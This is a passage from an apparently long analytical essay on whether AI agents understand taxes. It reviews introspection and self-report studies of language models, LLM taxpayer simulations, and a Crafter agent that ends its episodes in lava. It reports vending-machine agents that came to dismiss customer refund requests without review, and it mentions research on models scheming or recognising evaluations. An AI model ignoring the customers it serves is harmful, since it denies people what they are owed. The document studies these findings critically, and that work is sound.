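Someone can also know a fact and fail to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for this in gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small language model. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid. It could see the whole grid at every step, and it wrote out its reasoning before choosing a direction. In three cases, it chose to walk into a wall even though it correctly answered that a wall was in the way when the researchers asked about the same position.

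The researchers present these as illustrations, from a study of 3,194 decisions, and do not say how common such cases were. They asked the questions separately, so the model may not have had the answer in mind when it moved. For a broader measure, they used probes to estimate what the model "believed" about its position, and its past choices to estimate how much it valued each square. They define the belief-action gap as

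R = max E[g(*a*′)] − E[g(*a*)].

Here *a* is the action the model took, *g* is the value of the position an action leads to, and E is the average over the positions the model might believe it is in. The maximum is over every available action *a*′. The gap is zero if the model did what was best given its beliefs, even if the beliefs were wrong.

The same measure would work for a model that played the trading game. Suppose the model believes there is an 80% chance that the deduction is 7 coins and a 20% chance that it is 3. Trading would then yield 3.8 coins on average and resting would yield 4, so a model that traded would have a gap of 0.2. If the model knew the deduction before choosing, it could rest when the deduction was 7 and trade when it was 3, and would average 4.6 coins. The researchers count the 0.6 gain over always resting separately, as the value of better information.

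In the grid, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned. Better information about its location doesn't explain the drop, since a probe identified the model's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Changes in its preferred move also had little to do with its answers to direct questions about the grid. In 682 cases where the preferred move changed during reasoning, the correctness of those answers changed in only 14.

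The size of the gap is uncertain, because the estimated values predicted only 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning in new positions, with four moves to choose from. Okcu and colleagues also warn that what a probe decodes may not be what the model believes. Their evidence still shows that a correct answer about a situation doesn't guarantee a sensible action in it. Adding one sentence to the model's reasoning, saying that its second choice of move was correct, often had a much larger effect. It changed the preferred move in every case where the model had been less than 70% likely to make its eventual choice.

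A model playing the trader might therefore answer correctly that a new tax leaves it 3 coins per trade, and then trade anyway because its reasoning covered only how to find customers. Newer and larger models may do this less often, but a test made up only of questions would not detect it.

### Language models as taxpayers

Economists have begun to use language models as simulated taxpayers, so some models' behaviour does depend on a tax. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households for 120 months. A language model decided how much each household worked and consumed, using information about taxes, wages, prices and interest rates. Every quarter, each household also reviewed a record of its past decisions and economic conditions. Another language model played the government and set the tax rates.

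Unlike the workers in the AI Economist simulations, the households start with whatever the language model learned about taxes from text, so a household could cut its hours in the first month of a high tax, before it had paid any. But the study compared tax systems by how well they combined equality and productivity. The government run by a language model came first and the economy with no taxes came last. Wages, prices and payments from the government all changed along with the taxes, so we can't tell from the results how much of a household's behaviour was a response to the tax itself.

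In *Investigating Tax Evasion Emergence*, Lazebnik and Shami (2025) wanted to see whether tax evasion would arise among simulated taxpayers without anyone suggesting it. In a well-known economic model by Allingham and Sandmo (1972), evasion is an option from the start because taxpayers can declare a different income from the one they earned. Lazebnik and Shami gave each taxpayer a personality and combined a language model with reinforcement learning to make its decisions. Some taxpayers moved into the informal economy, and when and how far they did so depended on their personality, the stories they heard and how efficiently they thought the government provided public goods.

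The last of these is what we would expect from someone who knows what taxes are for, and it resembles the case of the Americans whose dislike of a tax depended on which of its uses they had just listed. But there are other explanations. If better public goods also made the taxpayers better off, reinforcement learning could have produced the same pattern from payoffs alone. And although nobody suggested evasion to the language model during the simulation, it may have reproduced a common story from its training text, in which people evade taxes, often while complaining about wasteful governments.

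The researchers could separate these explanations by changing the wording while keeping the payments the same. The simulated taxpayers would owe a tax in one version and, in another, the same amount to a club that provided the same services and that they were free to leave. A taxpayer that used its knowledge of taxes should resign from the club if it thought the services were poor, but recognise that it could not opt out of the tax.

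### Knowledge and behaviour apart

An agent can therefore change its behaviour because of a tax without knowing what a tax is, or know what a tax is without changing its behaviour. The table gives an example of each combination in the trading game, just after the deduction has risen from 3 coins to 7.

| | Soon stops trading | Goes on trading |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows what a tax is** | The accountant, who wants the coins | A person who can explain the tax but isn't paying attention to her earnings |
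| **Does not know what a tax is** | The trading agent | An agent that chooses at random and learns nothing |

If a language model knows what a tax is, it could belong in either cell of the top row. Where it belongs may depend on its instructions, because a model that has no use for coins has no reason to stop trading when it loses them. An experimenter would have to tell it to keep as many coins as possible, and check that it rested when customers simply paid less, before concluding that it had failed to act on its knowledge.

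## Reporting a tax

A language model may know what a tax is and stop trading when the tax rises, yet fail to report why it stopped. It might write, falsely, that its customers had been rude. Writing "I stopped because of the tax" would not be a report either if the model wrote it only because people in its training text so often complain that taxes make work pointless.

### Four conditions for a report

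A statement about the speaker's own state is a report if it meets four conditions:

1. It has the right content, so it describes the state and describes it correctly.
2. The state it describes produces it.
3. It would change if the state changed.
4. The speaker could not have produced it equally well from evidence that outsiders also have.

A statement can come from a state and still not change when the state does. If a car's fuel light comes on because the tank is low and then jams, it stays on after the driver fills up. The fourth condition excludes speakers who work out facts about themselves from evidence that others could also use. A man may learn from his bank statement that he has been buying more coffee, but his wife could learn the same thing from it.

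"When I trade, I expect to lose 3 coins to a tax" describes the speaker. The whole sentence is a report in this sense only if something in the speaker's state accounts for the word "tax" as well as the number. "The tax office takes 3 coins from every trade" is not a report, because it describes the market and anyone who has read the notice at the gate can say it.

A till shows the difference between reporting a number and reporting that the number is a tax. After each sale, its display reads "Tax: 3". The 3 comes from the till's memory, which nobody could read without opening the till, and if someone changes the stored number to 7, the display changes too. But the manufacturer programmed the word "Tax", which would stay on the display if a gang bought the till and used it for its own collections. At most, the till reports the number it stores.

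The parrot that squawks "tax" at an official stamp does worse, because it isn't describing itself and any bystander can see the stamp. A parrot that squawked "hungry" only when it was hungry would come closer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that other people don't have. A person can tell that she is hungry without watching what she does. The parrot's squawk would also come from its hunger and stop once it had eaten, but on Brandom's account it would still mean nothing to the bird.

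The accountant can meet all four conditions. She says that she stopped trading because the tax rose to 7 coins. If the tax had stayed at 3, she would have kept trading and had nothing to explain. If she had known that a thief was taking the 7 coins, she would have blamed the thief. Someone watching her might guess her reason but couldn't rule out that she stopped because she was tired.

### When people explain themselves

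People do not always know why they did something. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, *Telling more than we can know*, for the finding that people often confabulate, or make up explanations of their own behaviour without realising it.

Suppose the accountant rests on Fridays and says she does so because of the Friday tax, but her diary shows that she began a month before the council announced the tax. Her explanation is sincere, and it is plausible because taxes do discourage people from trading. But a stranger who knew that about taxes would have given the same explanation, and she would have given it whatever had actually led her to rest.

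Later research suggests that people can sometimes do much better. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) discusses studies that compare how much people say each feature of an option matters to them with how much it affects their choices. The results vary, and the highest correlation so far is about 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. We shouldn't expect a language model to describe its choices perfectly when people can't, but its descriptions need the same check against its choices.

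### The poem and the thermometer

Language models learn from many human explanations, so they can easily produce one that sounds right. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model wrote that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not do. They concluded that it was imitating the way people talk about writing.

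Comșa and Shanahan were more favourable to another example, which concerned the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Gemini has no direct access to the setting, and its training text cannot reveal it, because the user chooses it for each conversation. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding for "love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

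Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. The temperature affected the sentence about elephants, and the sentence affected the answer, so they accept the answer as a minimal case of introspection. They do not claim that the model was conscious of anything.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she says that she has a fever, her statement is accurate and her temperature caused it, but she hasn't introspected. They would count a process as introspection only if it gives a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use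 with the same amount of computation or less.

They also tested four models on the temperature task, two from OpenAI and two from Google. The models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs, which are creatures from a computer game. Whatever the real setting, they nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one. In a second study, the models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models, and no better than chance at either, so they could not reliably infer the temperature even from the text.

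The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "introspection", and Comșa and Shanahan call their own definition lightweight. For a tax, the stricter standard is more useful. If an agent concludes from its record of trades that it has been avoiding a tax, an economist with the same record could have concluded this without asking the agent. The agent's statement adds evidence only if the agent draws on something that the economist can't see, or could work out only with far more effort.

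### Describing what training taught

To find out whether a model's description of itself comes from inside the model, researchers have to keep the answer out of the conversation. They can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) and then ask about the result in a fresh conversation. Betley and colleagues (2025), whose work Plunkett and colleagues summarise and build on, fine-tuned models to be risk-seeking or risk-averse. The models could then describe these tendencies with significant accuracy, although nothing in the conversation revealed them and the training examples showed the behaviour without describing it.

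To get more detailed descriptions, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character chose between options that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100, and the character chose whichever option scored higher. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights.

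The researchers then had the fine-tuned models make 50 new choices for each character, and used these choices to work out which weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models couldn't look back at their choices, and they couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. As a control, the researchers asked the original models the same questions without fine-tuning them.

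| Correlation between the weights stated and the weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original model's statements, compared with the fine-tuned model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model after practice at describing weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

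In the practice shown in the third row, the models trained on correct descriptions of the weights for half the characters, then described the weights they used for the other half, so they couldn't recite answers from training.

The control makes it very unlikely that the fine-tuned models were just guessing. The results for new characters are weaker evidence. No fine-tuning had set those characters' preferences, so the model relied on its general beliefs about, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The same beliefs could produce both its choices and its description of them, and an outsider who had read *Les Misérables* might describe the choices just as well.

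It is also unclear how the models arrived at their descriptions. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models introspected, and that learning to make the choices may also have taught the models to state matching weights. If a model uses one stored state, roughly "Macbeth likes high ceilings", both to choose and to answer, its answer comes from the state it describes. But if fine-tuning created two separate states, one for choosing and one for answering, the answer is accurate but is not a report. Researchers could test which is the case by editing the state used for choosing and asking the model again.

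*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) indicates that the mechanism could be simple. A very small addition to a model's weights was enough to make it describe a trained behaviour, and adding a single fixed pattern to its internal activity reproduced the effect. The patterns were specific to one domain, which suggests that the models hadn't acquired a general ability to inspect themselves.

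Another way to test for inside information is to give an outsider the same evidence. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than another model trained on examples of that behaviour did. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, the model might have done this by silently working out its response and then describing it. A trader could likewise imagine a tax of 7 coins, correctly predict that she would rest, and still be wrong about why she would.

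### Planting a thought

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes tests in which Lindsey directly changed the internal states of models from the AI company Anthropic. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's internal activity when someone asked about dust and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before writing the word and correctly identified the concept.

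When the pattern was injected at the best strength and place in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect a thought. Lindsey also checked whether the patterns simply made the model more likely to say yes. They did not increase its yes answers to unrelated questions it normally answered no.

In one failure, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and then wrote that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. He warns that only the detection and the name of the concept are known to depend on the injected state, so when the model added that a thought felt like "a gentle intrusion", it may have been confabulating. One sentence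 can therefore contain both a report and an invention, as with the number and the word on the till.

Singh and colleagues doubt that even the detections in Lindsey's experiment show that a model noticed a change to its internal activity. A model that noticed only that something was odd would give the same answers. They therefore added trials in which they left the model's activity alone and used the prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had shown much the same pattern as Claude in the original task, often classed these prompts as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues asked the models to choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and neither, both failed to tell the two manipulations apart reliably.

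This is a serious problem for the claim that those two models monitor their internal activity. It is less clear what it means for Claude Opus 4.1, which Singh and colleagues couldn't test in this way because outsiders can't alter its activity. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could often name an injected word while also copying out an unrelated sentence they were given, so they could separate an injected thought from the text to some extent.

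Naming the concept may also be harder than noticing a disturbance. According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models detect that something is wrong but cannot identify the concept. Training seems to help a lot. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of concepts absent from the training, with no false alarms. An agent that could only notice disturbances might be able to report that something about its earnings had changed, but not that the change was a tax.

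Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model predicts labels derived from its own internal activity. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), the labels divided sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" into two groups. A simple classifier given only the input predicted the labels as well as the model did. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common answer. The model's original success is therefore not evidence that it had access to its internal activity.

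For introspection in a strong sense, they also require the system to represent its state *as* its own. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number passed a threshold could be very accurate without doing this. The four conditions for a report don't include this requirement, which is why a till can come so close to meeting them. Even a system that met this stronger condition would need a state that distinguished a tax from other losses before it could report a tax.

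### Reporting a hidden charge

Suppose a language model plays a trading game, and its training rewards it only for the coins it keeps. Before each round, the screen shows what every job pays. After some jobs, the game removes part of the pay, but nothing the model reads mentions a deduction. The model learns to avoid those jobs when other jobs leave it with more coins. Later, someone asks what it has learned, and it answers, "There is a 30 per cent tax on market jobs."

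The figure of 30 per cent might be a report. The word "tax" could not be, for the following reason:

1. Part of a statement reports a feature of a state only if that part would change if the feature changed.
2. Apart from chance, training on the loss alone leaves a model in the same state whether a tax office or a gang takes the coins.
3. So no part of the model's answer depends on which of them took the coins.
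4. So the word "tax" does not report that the loss is a tax.

The second step is the result proved earlier for any learner with the same experience. That result would not apply if, for example, an error message in the game mentioned the tax office.

If the word "tax" doesn't come from the training in the game, it must come from what the model had learned before. It may be a habit, because people who write about deductions from pay often call them taxes. It may also be a guess based on the pattern of losses. If the game takes 10% of low earnings and 30% of high ones, anyone who saw that pattern could sensibly guess that it was an income tax, because income tax rates often rise with earnings.

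A sensible guess can be very accurate without being a report. Suppose that, after learning to expect a loss of 30%, the model calls it a tax nine times in ten and extortion once. The same answers would be right 90% of the time in a world where a tax office takes the 30%, but only 10% of the time in a world where a gang takes it. A researcher who tested the model only in the world with the tax office could mistake its guesses for reports.

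The argument also assumes that the model can observe what jobs pay before the deduction. Otherwise, like the trading agent, it could report at most what a job pays after the deduction, not the loss.

An externalist might object that because a tax caused the model's state, the state is about a tax. Even then, the model would not be reporting that the loss is a tax. Similarly, a woman who points at a stranger and says "that man is tall" may be talking about a spy, but she hasn't reported that he is one.

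### An experiment

The method that Plunkett and colleagues used for preferences could be adapted to test this. The model would play as 100 traders, each choosing between a market job with a hidden charge and a harbour job without one. For each trader, a random draw would determine whether the charge was a fixed sum or a share of the pay, and how large it was. The model's reward would be the number of coins the trader kept.

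The researchers would first have to work out from the model's choices what it had learned. If the harbour job pays *h* coins, a trader who loses a share *t* of market pay should switch to the market when the job there pays more than

h / (1 − t),

while a trader who loses a fixed sum *c* should switch above

h + c.

If the harbour job pays 7 coins, the switch comes at 10 under either a 30% share or a fixed charge of 3. If it pays 14, the switch comes at 20 under the share and at 17 under the fixed charge. A model whose choices matched these figures would have learned the difference between the two charges.

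In a new conversation, the researchers would ask how much each trader loses on market jobs that pay 10 and 20 coins. The right answers are 3 and 6 coins for the share, and 3 coins each time for the fixed charge. The original model, which never played the game, would answer the same questions as a control. The researchers would then lower the share to 10%, continue training until the model's choices had adjusted, and ask again. If its answers fell to 1 and 2, its statements about the loss would have changed along with what it had learned. The model might instead adjust its choices but be unable to state the charge. That result would be consistent with the argument, which only sets a limit on what the model could report.

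The researchers would also ask the trained model what the loss was. For comparison, they would give a written description of the losses to a model that had never played the game and ask it to name them. If both models used the word "tax" about equally often, the trained model's choice of word would not be evidence that it had information beyond the description.

To check whether the model's use of the word "tax" came from earlier text, researchers could train two copies of it on different stories before the game. In one set of stories, the tax office takes a share of people's earnings and gangs demand a fixed sum. In the other, these roles are swapped. Both copies would then play the same game with the same losses. If the copies gave different names to a loss of 30%, the difference must have come from the stories.

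A further version could give the model a chance to report a tax. During the game, some traders would get refunds when the collector took too much, and others would get threats when they complained. The word "tax" would still never appear. If the model later called the loss a tax for the refunded traders and extortion for the threatened ones, its choice of word would depend on something it had learned in the game. The researchers would still have to find out whether the model had learned more than that refunds go with the word "tax".

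### Vending machines that pay to think

Some language models have run simulated businesses in which their own thinking costs money. The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a test of 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, that Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School ran with the company Andon Labs. Each model ran a vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500 and instructions to maximise profit. The model had to find suppliers, set prices and deal with complaints.

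The simulation charged each agent $2 a day, plus a fee for the tokens (small pieces of text) it read and wrote. The daily charge came to $730 over a year, more than the agent's starting money, but thinking less didn't reduce it, so only the token fee gave the agent a reason to think less. Neither charge was a tax in the sense used here, because no public authority imposed them and the token fee paid for something specific.

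Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the agents' reasoning logs showed that they decided refunds carefully at first but later dismissed most requests, often without reviewing them. In his reading, the agents realised that thinking about a refund was itself a burden, so they sometimes ignored the request.

The logs are good evidence that the agents' written reasoning about refunds changed, but weaker evidence that the token fee was the reason. An agent that ignores a request saves the fee for considering it and also keeps the customer's money. If a refund is worth $3 and considering it costs 5 cents, nearly all the saving comes from not paying the refund. To test this, the researchers could run the same business without the token fee. If the agents still dismissed as many requests unread, the fee would not explain the change.

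Whether a log entry is a report also depends on which part of it we consider. Suppose an agent writes, "Thinking costs money, so I'll skip this request." If its instructions explained the token fee, it could have taken "thinking costs money" from them, and anyone who read them could have written the same words. If it had seen only its balance fall, it would have had to infer the fee. In either case, "so I'll skip this request" presents the fee as the agent's reason for its decision, and that could be a report.

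To test this, the researchers could pause an agent just after it had written the sentence, delete the clause about cost and let it continue. If it still skipped the request, the written reason may not have led to the decision. They could also raise the fee and see whether the agent mentioned cost more often as it skipped more requests. Soltes suggests that the logs can sometimes resemble evidence of *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" that criminal law uses to establish intent. These tests matter for that suggestion because a log can be evidence of why an agent refused a refund only if the reasons in it influenced the refusal.

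The researchers could also rename the token fee a "computation tax" in the instructions without changing the amount. The agents' logs would then probably contain the word "tax", but the agents would have copied it from the instructions.

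## Wording claims to match the evidence

Researchers can overstate what is known about an agent when they describe its behavior, just as an agent can when it copies the word "tax" from its instructions. A recent study of an agent in a computer game is a good test case because it includes enough detail to check each description against the data.

### An agent in the game Crafter

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, asked whether an agent with model-free training still learns a model of its world. Their agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft where it gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and has to eat, drink and sleep. It earns a reward of 1 the first time in each episode that it completes one of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. Its reward also falls by 0.1 for each health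 point it loses and rises by 0.1 for each one it recovers. Its health has a maximum of 9 points, and the episode ends when it runs out.

The researchers changed one element of an observation and compared the value function's predictions of future reward. For the diamond test, they took moments just before the agent first collected a diamond in an episode, when it was facing the diamond and carrying the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. They made one version without the pickaxe, one with stone in place of the diamond, and one with both changes. They expected the value function to predict the most reward for the original.

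| Test | Expected to have the highest value | Compared with | States that fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond and iron pickaxe | Three versions lacking one or both | 3,330 of 3,483 (95.61%) |
| Iron | Iron and stone pickaxe | Three versions lacking one or both | 5,757 of 6,567 (87.67%) |
| Plant | Ripe plant | The same plant, unripe | 1,870 of 1,883 (99.31%) |

Ranking the versions at random would succeed about 25% of the time with diamonds and iron, and 50% with plants. Only the edited elements differed between versions, so they must have caused the differences in prediction. The success rates also rose during training as the agent got better at each achievement.

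All of this evidence comes from one agent, trained from one random seed. The reported 95% confidence interval for diamonds, 94.9% to 96.3%, accounts for chance variation in which states came up in this agent's episodes, but not for variation between agents trained from different seeds.

### Whether the value function learned a rule

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function has learned when a diamond can be collected, not just that diamonds go with reward. Their test doesn't quite establish this. Suppose the value function predicts a reward of 1.0 with neither item, 1.2 with only the pickaxe, 1.3 with only the diamond and 1.5 with both. It would pass the test, but the diamond adds 0.3 to the prediction whether or not the agent can mine it. A value function that had learned the rule should raise its prediction much more for the diamond when the agent has the pickaxe. The researchers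 could check this with the predictions they already have.

Another of their results makes it less likely that the effects of the two items simply add up. They took an early and a late observation from each episode and swapped the inventories, which list what the agent is carrying. In 89.1% of pairs, the late inventory lowered the predicted value of both observations. A full inventory seems to lower the prediction because it indicates that the agent has already earned most of the available reward. If a pickaxe alone also lowers the prediction, then it has the opposite effect when there is a diamond to mine, as the rule implies. But the swap could change all 12 inventory entries at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the pickaxe.

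The influence of the inventory also makes the method's scores harder to interpret. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, yet the value function typically predicts less reward for stone with a wood pickaxe than for stone without one. The researchers explain that stone is so common that the effect of the inventory outweighs the effect of the stone. That may be right, but then a low score isn't evidence that the agent hasn't learned a rule, even though a high score is evidence that it has. A different test could help, such as checking whether the policy tries to mine stone without a pickaxe.

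Their tests of water and food are better evidence that the value function responds to combinations. They measured how much visible water added to the prediction at different levels of health and thirst. In 82.25% of states, it added most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health. The figure for visible cows, which the agent can eat, was 83.24%.

Whether this amounts to a "world model" depends on the definition. The researchers describe a world model as something that lets an agent predict the future, but the value function outputs only a single number, an estimate of future reward. That number could be accurate even if the agent doesn't predict where it will be or what it will be carrying. The Sokoban studies looked for an agent's future moves in its internal activity, and a similar search would give more direct evidence here.

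### Why the agent enters lava

The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes, 69.0% of which ended with the agent entering lava. They call this suicide and say that depression causes it. They define a "depressed" state as one in which the value function predicts negative future reward.

The reward rule offers a plainer explanation. Lava ends the episode immediately, with no penalty. Suppose the agent has full health and has completed every achievement. It can then earn more reward only by recovering health, and it has to lose some first. If it loses a health point at step *D* and recovers it at a later step *U*, its discounted reward changes by

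−0.1 × γ^(D−1) + 0.1 × γ^(U−1),

where γ is the discount factor, 0.99. The recovery comes later, so discounting shrinks it more and the total is always negative. For a point lost at the first step and recovered 20 steps later, it is about −0.018. An agent that slowly starves from full health loses 0.9 before discounting. Entering lava costs nothing, so it can be the best choice available under this rule.

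An agent can benefit from ending the episode even when it has not found a diamond. At a discount factor of 0.99, a diamond 230 steps away is worth only about 0.1 now, the same as avoiding the immediate loss of one health point. This may help explain why 64.2% of episodes without a diamond ended in lava, compared with 78.0% of those with one.

The moments before the agent entered lava fit this explanation fairly well. In 99.2% of them, its food, water or energy had fallen to 2 or below, so it was likely to start losing health soon unless it found supplies. But the value function predicted negative reward in only 71.84% of them, so by the researchers' own definition the agent was not "depressed" in more than a quarter of them. The researchers also give no figures for similar moments when the agent stayed out of the lava, so we can't tell how unusual these levels were.

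The agent might also have been careless. When it has almost no reward left to earn, it loses almost nothing by walking into lava by mistake, so training does little to make it careful. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers could recreate the moments before the agent entered lava, but with the lava on the agent's other side. If the agent's preferred move changed to be toward the lava's new position, that would suggest it had been heading for the lava. If its preferred move stayed the same, the lava had probably just been in its path.

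The researchers trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, including in lava. They report that it no longer ended episodes in this way and collected diamonds and ate plants much more often. This is good evidence that the missing penalty mattered, but a penalty would discourage carelessness as well as deliberate exits. The second agent's learning rate also fell over 10 billion steps, while the first agent's was set to fall over 100 billion. This difference may explain some of the improvement.

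Neither explanation requires the agent to have a mood. A value function that predicts a small loss when health is about to fall is making the kind of prediction it was trained to make. The policy also doesn't use the value function when it chooses a move. The value function's predictions shaped the policy during training, but at the edge of the lava both are responding to the same observation. The word "suicide" also implies that the agent knows it will die and intends to, but nobody tested whether it does.

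The table rewrites the main claims so that they say only what the data support.

| Claim | Wording that fits the data |
|---|---|
| The value function has learned when a diamond is collectible. | In one trained agent, predicted reward was highest with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe in 95.61% of the states tested. |
| It has learned that iron requires a stone pickaxe. | In the same agent, predicted reward was highest with both in 87.67% of states. |
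| It has learned the requirement for eating a plant. | It predicted more reward from a ripe plant than from an unripe one in 99.31% of states. |
| It has learned that the world contains finite reward. | It usually predicts less reward when the agent carries items typical of late play. |
| It contains a world model. | Its predictions depend on several features that matter for reward, and the value of water and food depends on the agent's condition. |
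| Depression causes the agent to commit suicide. | The agent entered lava in 69.0% of episodes. The value function predicted negative reward just before 71.84% of these endings. |
| A penalty counters depression. | A second agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for death, reportedly stopped ending episodes this way. |

The reworded claims are still interesting. Training for reward alone produced a value function that responds to detailed features of the game. A gap in the reward rule apparently led an otherwise capable agent to end most of its episodes early. A designer who read only that the agent was depressed might not look for that gap.

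### Morgan's canon

Since the 1890s, psychologists who study animals have had a rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one would be enough. It is called Morgan's canon, after the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan. The reward rule can explain why an agent enters lava, so under the canon we should not also attribute despair to the agent. We also should not say that the trading agent understands taxes, because its two estimates explain everything it does.

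The canon helps us judge what a particular body of evidence supports, but it can mislead anyone who treats that judgment as a discovery about the agent. If we had only the accountant's record of trades and rests, we would follow the canon and describe her as a cost learner, even though we know from talking to her that she understands taxes.

It can also be hard to say which ability is lower. Researchers found plans inside the Sokoban agent, but someone applying the canon might have explained its moves as a large collection of habits, since its training was model-free. A single planning mechanism might be simpler than thousands of separate habits, although planning sounds like the higher ability.

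### Names that promise too much

Programmers face a version of this problem whenever they name part of a program. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", labels such as "UNDERSTAND" for parts of a program that may not understand anything. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his suggestion that a programmer call such a part "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, quotes another of his examples, in which a program that stores "happiness is a state of mind" looks much less impressive after the programmer renames "state of mind" as "G1073".

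In the trading game, the programmer could rename the variable "tax" as "G17". The agent would learn the same estimates, but someone reading the code would be less tempted to say that the agent had learned about taxes. Similarly, "depressed state" could become "state with predicted value below zero".

But renaming a routine doesn't prove that the program lacks the ability. A calculator still adds if its programmer calls the addition routine "G12", and anyone can confirm this by checking its answers. McDermott objected to assuming an ability before anyone had shown it, so a programmer can restore the old name once someone has.

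Mitchell argues that such words, even when meant only as shorthand, can mislead the public and unconsciously influence how experts themselves think about their systems. For example, a researcher on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, said that it "thought it would win", though his colleagues presumably knew that it did not think as people do. Mitchell finds the same problem in the names of tests. If a test containing only sums were called "Tax Understanding", people would be inclined to conclude that any model with a high score understood taxes.

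### Lessons from teaching apes to sign

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) base the warnings in *Lessons from a Chimp* on attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. This looked like a new phrase, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Her trainers had no estimate of how often such fitting pairs of signs would occur by chance.

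The psychologist Herb Terrace, who initially hoped for success, recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unintentionally prompting Nim's signs. Nim's famous "sentence" of 16 signs was a repeated request for an orange. Terrace asked whether the chimpanzees had learned only that signing frantically about a treat made it arrive sooner. If so, they were learning only from costs and rewards.

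Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on whether AI systems "scheme", or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. They recommend that researchers count how often a behaviour occurs instead of relying on anecdotes, include control conditions, define in advance what would count as evidence, and avoid unduly mentalistic language. One of their examples is a study in which models could tell whether a transcript came from a test. Its title says that models "often know when they are being evaluated", but a model that can sort transcripts may not realise when it is being tested itself. Similarly, an agent that can sort records of taxed and untaxed trades might not recognise that its own next trade will be taxed.

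By these standards, the Crafter study supports its claim about diamonds well and its claim about suicide in lava much less well. The diamond test specifies the expected result and counts successes over thousands of states. The suicide claim also has counts, but no comparison that would distinguish suicide from carelessness or a sensible response to the reward rule.

Summerfield and colleagues also suggest retelling menacing-sounding experiments as harmless stories. In Crafter, the programmer could call the lava a "door home" and leave the rewards unchanged. The agent receives symbols rather than words, so it would learn to use the door just as it learned to enter lava. Observers would probably say it went home when it had nothing left to do.

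This advice has drawbacks. Summerfield and colleagues accept that running every possible control could delay urgent results while AI systems are improving quickly. They also say that mental terms can be part of a reasonable description and are often hard to avoid entirely. Even "the agent predicts" is mildly mentalistic, but replacing it with a description of every calculation would make most papers very hard to read.

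### When mental terms are justified

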